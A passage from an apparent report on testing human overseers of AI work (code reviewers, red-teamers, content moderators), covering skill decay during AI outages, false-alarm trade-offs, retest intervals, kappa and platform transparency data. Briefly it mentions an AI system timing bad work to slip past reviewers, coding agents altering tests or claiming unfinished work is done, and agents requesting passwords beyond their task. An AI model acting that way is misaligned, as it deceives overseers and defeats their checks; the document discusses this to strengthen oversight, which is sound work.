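The same calculation gives a pass mark. If reviewers must detect at least half of all errors throughout the wait, with 5 per cent false alarms, they have to detect about 60 per cent when it begins. If they began at 50 per cent, they would be down to about 41 per cent by the fourth decision. To detect at least 90 per cent throughout, they would have to start at about 96 per cent. The employer also has to allow for the time between the last test and the outage, since a reviewer who scored 60 per cent in January may no longer do so in June.

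Gan and Gan chose the 10 per cent loss and the four periods only to show the arithmetic. The required reserve may be smaller in practice. Reviewers who check work by hand during the outage are practising, which could slow or stop the loss. People already in training may qualify before the four periods end, or the employer may be able to bring in outside experts. Staff turnover increases the required reserve, because a team loses capability whenever a trained reviewer leaves, even if the others keep up their skill.

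### A guaranteed minimum or the lowest expected loss

An employer can choose the amount of practice that minimises its total expected costs, or it can guarantee a minimum detection rate whenever the AI fails. These two approaches can lead to very different decisions.

Suppose practice costs $20,000 a year and would raise the share of errors overseers catch during an outage from 40 to 70 per cent. If an outage brings ten errors, each costing $50,000 if missed, practice would prevent an expected $150,000 of harm per outage. With a one in ten chance of an outage each year, that is $15,000 a year, which is less than practice costs, but with a two in ten chance it is $30,000, and practice is worth it. Few organisations know the chance of a rare outage well enough to tell these cases apart.

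A guaranteed minimum avoids this problem because it applies however unlikely the outage is. It also holds if errors become more common when the AI is down, for example because one software change both broke the checker and introduced the errors. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and an employer that sets it too high will pay for skill it rarely uses.

In Gan and Gan's simulations, guaranteeing at least 50 per cent detection raised costs only when the organisation used the best checker. With the two weaker checkers, it would have kept enough skill to meet that minimum anyway.

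The difference is greatest if somebody can choose when errors happen. Gan and Gan discuss an attacker, or an AI system trying to get bad work past its reviewers. The organisation with the best checker misses few errors on average but nearly four-fifths of them at the start of an outage, which is when an attacker would strike. A guaranteed minimum limits this weakness only for the kinds of error it covers, and it does not protect against so many attempts that people can't inspect them all.

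### Accepting more false alarms

Reviewers can also catch more errors during an outage by flagging work more readily, which takes no extra skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, accepting 20 per cent false alarms instead of 5 raises the best-equipped organisation's detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

Allowing more false alarms lowers the skill that a given target requires. To detect 90 per cent of errors, reviewers need a capability of 8.31 at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 4.26 at a 20 per cent rate. Someone who catches 68 per cent of errors at the lower rate could catch 90 per cent at the higher one.

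Accepting more false alarms means extra work on sound cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the reviewers start with a hit rate of 50 per cent. If they flagged changes more readily, so that their false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 20 per cent, they would catch about three more faults and wrongly flag about 150 more sound changes. A company that can hold those changes for a day may accept that, but a moderation team might have to remove or delay thousands of users' harmless posts.

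Even this is not enough for very strict targets. Detecting 99 per cent of errors requires a capability of 15.5 at the lower false-alarm rate and 9.8 at the higher one, while the organisation with the intermediate checker has 2.46. An employer with such a target would do better to delay the work, suspend the service or set up a second independent check than to rely on training.

An employer that plans to use a looser threshold during an outage should test reviewers under that instruction, because the formula assumes that people can change how readily they flag things without losing sensitivity, and some may not be able to.

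### How often to retest

The best general evidence on skill decay comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a statistical review of 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who did not use a skill lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

If the loss continued at the same proportional rate, after a year people would keep only about 28 per cent of their gains in accuracy. Many would then drop below the standard long before their annual test. But the review concerned skills that people had stopped using, and its figures are averages over very different tasks. It also measured the loss of gains made in training, which may not apply to a radiologist with 20 years of practice.

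It is even less certain how fast people lose the ability to judge AI output. The review covered tasks with a physical component, and an earlier review that Gan and Gan cite found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, so reviewers might lose skill faster than the six-and-a-half-month figure implies. But most reviewers still read code or reports every day, even if an AI does much of the checking, so they still get some practice. None of the studies described here measured the rate directly.

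The cytology societies drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of gap in the evidence. They wanted to test most practitioners every five years instead of every year, because there was no evidence that their abilities deteriorated within a year. That argument is reasonable for people who examine slides regularly, but it would be a poor one for reviewers who have handed most of the checking to an AI, since they no longer get that practice.

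The right retest interval also depends on how far above the requirement a reviewer starts. Suppose reviewers must detect 50 per cent of errors, and one reviewer detects 70 per cent, both with 5 per cent false alarms. If the reviewer gets no further practice and capability falls by 10 per cent a period, they will drop below the requirement after between five and six periods. With a 5 per cent decline each period, it would take between 11 and 12 periods, and with a 15 per cent decline, fewer than four. Someone who only just passed needs a retest, or more practice, much sooner.

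An employer without its own data could start by testing people every six months, with different cases each time, and then adjust the interval based on how the team's average score changes. It should also retest people after long leave, and when the AI or the kind of work changes enough to produce unfamiliar errors.

The first part of a retest should be scored separately. The skill-decay review warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. A reviewer who has not worked unaided for months may improve quickly over 200 cases, so their average would overstate how well they would do in the first hour of an outage. Twenty cases are too few to judge one person, but averaging the first 20 cases across a team would show whether people start badly.

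### Practice with the AI off

Letters about the Polish colonoscopy study proposed scheduling work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled, as well as separate audits with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have regular sessions without AI, structured assessments, and specific teaching on lesions that are hard to see. They also note that professional societies are writing training guidelines with little evidence to support them.

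Neither letter offers evidence that such sessions preserve or restore skill. In the colonoscopy studies, the Polish and Japanese doctors both alternated between assisted and unaided work, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. If AI caused that fall, unaided days alone did not prevent it. The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill, so their results don't show whether practice would restore it.

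Research on training in general is more encouraging. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review which found that medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But the review was about learning skills, not recovering those lost through using AI, and Gan and Gan say researchers still have to measure how long recovery takes.

What people do in these sessions probably matters more than whether the AI is off. A doctor who misses a growth during an unaided colonoscopy usually doesn't find out, so the practice doesn't correct the mistake, whereas a reviewer working through prepared cases can see immediately which errors they missed. If the Polish doctors' problem was attention rather than skill, an incentive to search carefully might have helped them more than extra unaided days. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that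 making people think before they accept an AI's advice might help, but this too is untested in colonoscopy.

If a reviewer spends half a day a week practising without AI, and gets through half as many cases in that time as they would with it, their weekly output falls by about 5 per cent. Practising on prepared cases takes more staff time, because the reviewer clears none of the real queue while doing them and somebody has to write them.

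Unaided practice on live work can also harm the people the AI protects. In Gan and Gan's simulation, reviewers detect 91 per cent of errors with the intermediate checker and 50 per cent alone. If they did a tenth of their live work unaided, about four more errors in every 100 would get through. For patients, the risk depends on how much the AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials have found higher detection rates with AI, but many observational studies have found no benefit. In the Norwegian study, AI helped only the less experienced doctors, so switching it off would have made little difference to the experienced doctors' patients. Trainees may need unaided practice most, but their patients may also lose the most from it, so a senior colleague should watch these procedures.

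For text and code, it is safer to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's. Reviewers get practice and feedback, and users keep the AI's protection as long as it checks the work before release. Reviewers who know that an AI will check after them may be less careful, so the employer should plant some errors that it knows the AI misses. Judging first is harder in a live colonoscopy, because the camera has moved on by the time the AI gives its opinion, so recordings or a simulator are better for practice.

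Once reviewers have unaided sessions, auditing that work separately from their AI-assisted work takes little extra effort. It is worth doing even if the sessions turn out not to preserve skill, because a combined score could stay level while better AI hides a decline in the reviewers' own performance. Cases for unaided review should be assigned at random or on a schedule fixed in advance. If reviewers choose the cases themselves, they will probably use AI for the hard ones, and their unaided results will look too good.

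A hospital can't expect these audits to detect a moderate decline in one doctor. A doctor who performs 500 colonoscopies a year and does a tenth of them without AI produces 50 unaided results a year. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 820 unaided results in each period, so the hospital would have to combine results from many doctors to detect it and use prepared recordings to assess individuals.

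## How would tests differ for reviewers, red-teamers and moderators?

Reviewers are the easiest overseers to test, because an examiner who plants an error in a piece of work knows the right answer. Tests for red-teamers and moderators need other sources of right answers, because red-teamers look for weaknesses nobody has listed yet and moderators apply written rules that experts interpret differently. AI may already judge some work better than any unaided person. Where it does, a test has to measure something narrower than finding errors.

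| | Reviewers | Red-teamers | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Whether code, research or an agent's proposed actions are sound | How a system can fail, and how badly | Whether a post breaks the platform's rules or the law |
| Usual AI help | Automated checkers, AI review comments, the agent's own explanations | Models that write test inputs, sort results and draft reports | Software that selects and ranks posts and highlights words |
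| Source of the right answer | Errors planted in verified work | Planted weaknesses, and new ones that other people can reproduce | A panel of experts applying one version of the policy |
| Main unaided task | Find the errors and pass the sound work | Explore a practice system within a time limit | Decide on unsorted posts and name the rule that applies |

### Reviewers of AI-written code

A coding agent sometimes asks permission to act, for instance to run a command or open a file, so its reviewer judges both the finished code and the agent's proposed actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they handle each. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers.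 This difference could be due to chance.

An employer should therefore test the two skills separately. To test how well a reviewer approves actions, an examiner could take the permission requests from a finished session and add some that go well beyond the task, such as a request to read stored passwords while correcting a spelling mistake. The reviewer would then allow or refuse each request. Only 20 per cent of the developers said they logged or audited agents' actions, so many employers would have to start keeping records before they could build such a test.

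A quiz about security risks would be a poor substitute. In one survey, 70 per cent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The survey did not record whether the approved actions were harmful, and some of the quick approvals may have been sensible.

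The volume of code makes it hard to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which one developer said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 300 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 50 hours. In the survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and 51 per cent had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 responses after removing those that looked careless, duplicated or machine-written.

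AI help with reviewing is common but far from universal. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) analyses 54,713 review comments that three AI agents left in 341 Python projects, but only 12 per cent of the surveyed developers said they relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code. More of them compared the code with the requirements (63 per cent) or inspected the differences between the old and new versions (56 per cent). An examiner should find out which AI tools a team uses before deciding what to switch off. The agent's own summary of its changes also counts as AI help, because it influences where the reviewer looks.

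These studies record what developers say they do and how they respond to comments, but not what share of real defects they catch. An employer has to plant defects to find that out.

A fair test of code review would have two parts. In the first, the reviewer reads several small changes thoroughly. In the second, the reviewer gets a change too large to read in the time allowed and has to choose which parts to inspect, as they would at work. The examiner should record those choices, because a reviewer who misses a fault in a file they never opened needs different training from one who read the file and saw nothing wrong. Some planted faults should be omissions, such as a requirement that the change silently skips, because 41 per cent of developers in the survey said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

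### Reviewers of AI-written research

Errors in research often lie in the method rather than in any one sentence. Suppose an AI-written study reports ten blood pressure readings from each of 20 patients, then uses a statistical test that treats the 200 readings as coming from 200 people. Readings from the same patient tend to be similar, so the test makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. An examiner can plant this error by replacing a correct analysis with this one.

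Another error to plant is a leak of test data into training. Suppose researchers train a model to recognise pneumonia on chest scans and divide the scans at random into a training set and a test set. Patients with several scans may then have some in each set. The model may recognise these patients instead of the disease, which would make its reported accuracy higher than its accuracy on new patients.

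A reviewer usually can't see this leak in the written report, so the test should supply the code and the list of patients, or give credit to a reviewer who asks how the researchers divided the scans. It should also include valid analyses that look unusual, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to every unfamiliar method will score well. The examiner can run the correct analysis, and so can also ask reviewers whether the study's conclusion holds despite the error, since rejecting a whole study over a harmless slip is also a mistake.

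People who reconcile other reviewers' reports need a different test. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers assess each paper and area chairs weigh the reviews. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 per cent but the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9 per cent, so each chair had more papers to handle. An area chair who is excellent at finding errors could still side with the wrong reviewer when two disagree. A test for area chairs should therefore include pairs of conflicting reports on a paper with a known flaw, where only one report identifies the flaw correctly.

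Reviewers also need to learn how they did on the test. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students for three months. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference, even after the researchers redesigned the software. People who get so little feedback have few chances to correct their judgement, so an examiner should show them which errors they missed and then stop using those cases in tests.

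### Red-teamers

A red-teamer's task is open-ended. If an examiner lists ten weaknesses in a real system and the candidate finds an eleventh, the candidate would get no credit under a fixed answer key for what may be the most valuable result. A result of no findings is also hard to interpret, because the system may be sound or the candidate may have missed everything.

A practice system solves part of this problem. The examiner builds or modifies a system with known weaknesses, as OffSec does with the simulated networks in its security exams. For a language model, each planted weakness could lead to something harmless, such as revealing an invented code word, so that nobody produces dangerous material during the test. The candidate gets the system's documentation and basic tools for sending inputs and recording outputs, but no AI that suggests or writes those inputs. Many red-teamers now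 use such AI at work, so examiners should expect candidates to find fewer weaknesses per hour without it.

Scoring candidates by how many weaknesses they find would reward them for collecting trivial ones. The table shows invented results for two candidates tested on a system with 12 planted weaknesses in six areas.

| | Severe (2 planted) | Moderate (4 planted) | Minor (6 planted) | Total found | Areas with a find |
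|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Farah | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Farah found three times as many weaknesses as Elif, but Elif found both severe ones. If the examiner awards 5 points for a severe weakness, 2 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one, they tie on 12 points. If a severe weakness is worth 10 points and a moderate one 3, Elif wins by 23 to 15. The examiner therefore has to choose the weights before anyone takes the test, and should report severity and coverage separately. A company about to release a system may want Elif to look for severe weaknesses and Farah to check that every area has been examined.

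When a practice system has only two severe weaknesses, a red-teamer's result depends heavily on luck. Someone with an even chance of finding each one would find both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. An employer should use several practice systems before judging anyone, and should change them between candidates.

The candidate may also find real weaknesses that the examiner did not plant. These should count if a second person can reproduce them from the candidate's notes and if judges who don't know who found them agree on their severity. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the examiner should decide in advance how many attempts must succeed, for example three out of ten.

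An examiner can't calculate what share of a system's unplanted weaknesses a candidate red-teamer found, because nobody knows how many there are. Estimating the total from the overlap between two people's finds would give too low a number, because both are likely to find the obvious weaknesses. If one person finds 20 and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the standard formula gives 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30 weaknesses in all. That formula assumes that a weakness found by one person is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject this method for counting moderation errors because an obvious error is more likely to turn up in both of the records being compared.

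Time limits also change what the test measures. A two-hour test favours people who know the common weaknesses and check them quickly, whereas a test of several days gives more weight to persistence and original ideas. The examiner can assess both in one long test by recording when the candidate found each weakness. Someone who found five in the first hour and none in the next seven has probably run out of ideas, while someone who is still finding them at the end might have found more with extra time.

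### What is left for moderators to decide

Moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, but software now makes most removals. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that automation accounted for 81 per cent of the 23.8 million posts and other items that Facebook removed in the European Union (EU) in the first half of 2025. The share was 99 per cent for spam, 49 per cent for hateful conduct, 15 per cent for bullying and harassment and 11 per cent for violence and incitement. People therefore made most removals in the last three categories, where decisions depend on who is speaking to whom and what they mean.

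Facebook's software also chooses many of the posts that moderators see, ranking them by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Some moderators have notes that explain certain words, and a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. A test without AI should remove the ranking and the highlighting. It should present the unsorted mix of posts that would arrive if the software failed, including many harmless ones, because moderators who normally see only suspicious posts may expect too many violations. Moderators should keep the written policy and any reference material that would still be available.

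Some cases also require moderators to consider both the platform's rules and the law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Facebook received about 650,000 such notices from users in those six months and had people review all of them. Reviewers first check the post against Facebook's rules and consider the law only if it passes. They removed content for breaking the rules after about 121,000 notices and restricted it as illegal after about 5,000. A test for these moderators should ask whether a post breaks the rules and whether it is illegal, and score the two answers separately, since someone can know the platform's rules well and still misjudge what is defamatory in Germany.

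### When experts disagree about the right answer

Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. One human reviewer thought it broke the rules on violence and incitement, and another thought it did not. Policy experts agreed with the second reviewer, as did Meta's Oversight Board in 2024. An examiner who used this video in a test could mark the first reviewer wrong only because other people had settled the question after much more work.

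The usual way to build an answer key for such cases is to have several experts judge each post independently. If five experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time, but their mistakes are probably related. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta point out that people who audit moderation share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they audit, so a mistake in the rulebook can affect everyone. At least one panel member should come from outside the moderation team, and every member should name the rule they applied. The panel also has to use a fixed version of the policy, because a decision that is correct in January may be wrong after the rules change in June.

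The examiner then needs to know how well a moderator agrees with the panel. Simple agreement is misleading, because two people who both leave most posts up will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a moderator and a panel judge the same 100 posts, a kappa of 1 means they agree on every post, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

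| | Panel: breaks the rules | Panel: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator removes it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Moderator leaves it up | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The moderator and the panel agree on 84 of 100 posts: both remove 12 and both leave up 72. Each removes 20 per cent of posts, so by chance both would remove 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, and both would leave up 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 68 per cent, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.50. A moderator who left every post up would agree with the panel 80 per cent of the time but have a kappa of 0.

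With only 100 posts, the true kappa of the moderator in the table could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.72. Kappa also depends on the share of posts that break the rules. This moderator has a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and the same rates would give a kappa of about 0.16 in a queue where only 2 per cent of posts break the rules. An employer therefore can't use the same kappa as the pass mark for tests with different mixes of posts, and should report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside it.

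Kappa is most useful for checking the experts before anyone tests the moderators. If two experts judge the posts separately and their kappa is only 0.5, the policy may be unclear, and it would be unfair to require moderators to reach 0.8 with the panel. The examiner could have the experts discuss the posts they disagree about, keep those on which one reading is clearly better, and return the rest to the policy writers. Posts that still divide the experts can help test whether a moderator knows when to ask for a second opinion, but they shouldn't decide who passes.

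### What platforms disclose

Article 42(2) of the Digital Services Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, already requires large platforms to publicly report how many people work on moderation in each official EU language, along with their qualifications, linguistic expertise, training and support. Platforms must also report indicators of accuracy.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, about 41 per cent fewer than in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). It removed roughly 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1 per cent of them by software without human review, according to Social Media Today. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* concludes from similar disclosures that millions of EU users on smaller platforms, including X, post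 in languages that no human moderator covers. A moderator's certificate should therefore name the languages in which the moderator passed.

Descriptions of training are much weaker evidence of skill. Meta states that its reviewers receive in-depth training and often specialise in certain policies and regions, but this doesn't show how well they judge. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, found that none of the platforms it reviewed explained how they decide to remove content.

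The accuracy figures are for automated systems, not moderators. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected these figures for the second half of 2025, when platforms first had to use a common template. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall, or the hit rate, is the share of rule-breaking items that were flagged.

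| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's figures are taken at face value, its systems missed nearly every violation but still judged 98.9 per cent of items correctly, because most items break no rule. The extremely low recall may reflect how YouTube counted violations. X's records are also inconsistent, since it marked almost none of its decisions as automated in the EU's public database but made many of them almost instantly. Agarwal and colleagues add that the Act does not define accuracy or require platforms to declare a target beforehand, so regulators have no fixed standard to compare the figures with.

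Successful appeals are some evidence of human error. Platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues show that such reversals set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, whatever leads users to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, aims to be wrong about no more than 3 per cent (30,000) and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. It has missed its target unless more than about 36 per cent of those reversals were themselves mistakes or had another cause, such as new evidence.

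The same reasoning can show that an individual moderator makes mistakes, but not that the moderator is accurate. If colleagues reverse 47 of a moderator's 1,000 removals on the original evidence, the moderator probably made at least about that many mistakes. A moderator with no reversals may be accurate or may deal with users who never appeal. Appeals against removals also don't cover harmful posts the moderator left up. Appealed cases are a good source of difficult test cases once a panel has checked them, but they cannot replace the test.

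### When AI judges better than any unaided person

Every test described so far assumes that somebody can establish the right answer and that a good overseer could reach it alone. The second assumption is becoming doubtful for some work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long the people took. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR had earlier found that the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months. It has since added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue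 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR measured how well models do the work, not how well they review it, but a model that writes better code than a reviewer will probably also notice faults the reviewer misses. Models do less well where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An employer should therefore compare its own reviewers with its AI on each kind of error before concluding that people have nothing to add.

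*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can now serve every purpose of code review at least as well as people, and more cheaply. On this view, having people approve AI-written code wastes the AI's speed and turns review into a rushed formality. The argument about volume is persuasive, since most developers in the survey agreed that people reading every line could not keep up. The claim that agents already match people at every part of the job is less certain. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6 per cent of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5 per cent of people's. But developers may have rejected correct suggestions, and the agents studied may be weaker than current ones.

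Researchers anticipated this problem with an approach called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check the results against experts' answers. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with specialist exam questions and with questions about long texts that participants had too little time to read. People chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant alone.

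In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate different answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. More recent results are less encouraging for cases where the AI is wrong, which matter most to an overseer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, described earlier, people with AI help got only about a quarter of those questions right.

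These experiments show that people can sometimes judge answers they could not have produced, but each experiment needed an independent source of right answers. Sandwiching relies on experts who are better than the model, so it loses that source when the model outperforms all the available experts. Gan and Gan also note that Bowman and colleagues took people's ability as given and did not examine how to maintain it. An employer can still use the method to test reviewers if it chooses problems whose answers it already knows, such as faults it planted or old code that later visibly failed.

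An employer can't honestly certify that a reviewer finds errors unaided if they miss almost all of them, but it can test whether they recognise the limit of their competence. Suppose a test mixes cases within a reviewer's ability with cases far beyond it, and lets them accept the work, reject it or say that they can't judge. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "can't judge" scores 0. A reviewer then gains on average by deciding only when they are more than 75 per cent likely to be right. One who decides all 100 cases and gets 70 right scores −20, while one who decides 60, gets 57 of those right and answers "can't judge" on the other 40 scores 48. The examiner should also require a minimum number of decisions on the easier cases, because otherwise a reviewer could avoid every mistake by never deciding.

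Reviewers can also check evidence for work they could not do themselves. If an AI reports that a change is safe because it passed a test, a reviewer can check whether the test covers the danger and whether the AI altered it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* warns that coding agents may alter tests. If the AI cites a document, the reviewer can read the passage. If a program has confirmed every step of a mathematical proof, someone still has to check that it proves the intended statement. An examiner can test this skill by giving reviewers complete arguments for an AI's conclusions, including the evidence, some of them sound and some with one faulty step.

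A test with the AI on can also show whether reviewers notice its mistakes. They can become suspicious without knowing the right answer, for example if the AI answers the same question differently when they reword it, or if its account of a program conflicts with what the program does when they run it. The examiner should count challenges to the AI's correct answers as false alarms.
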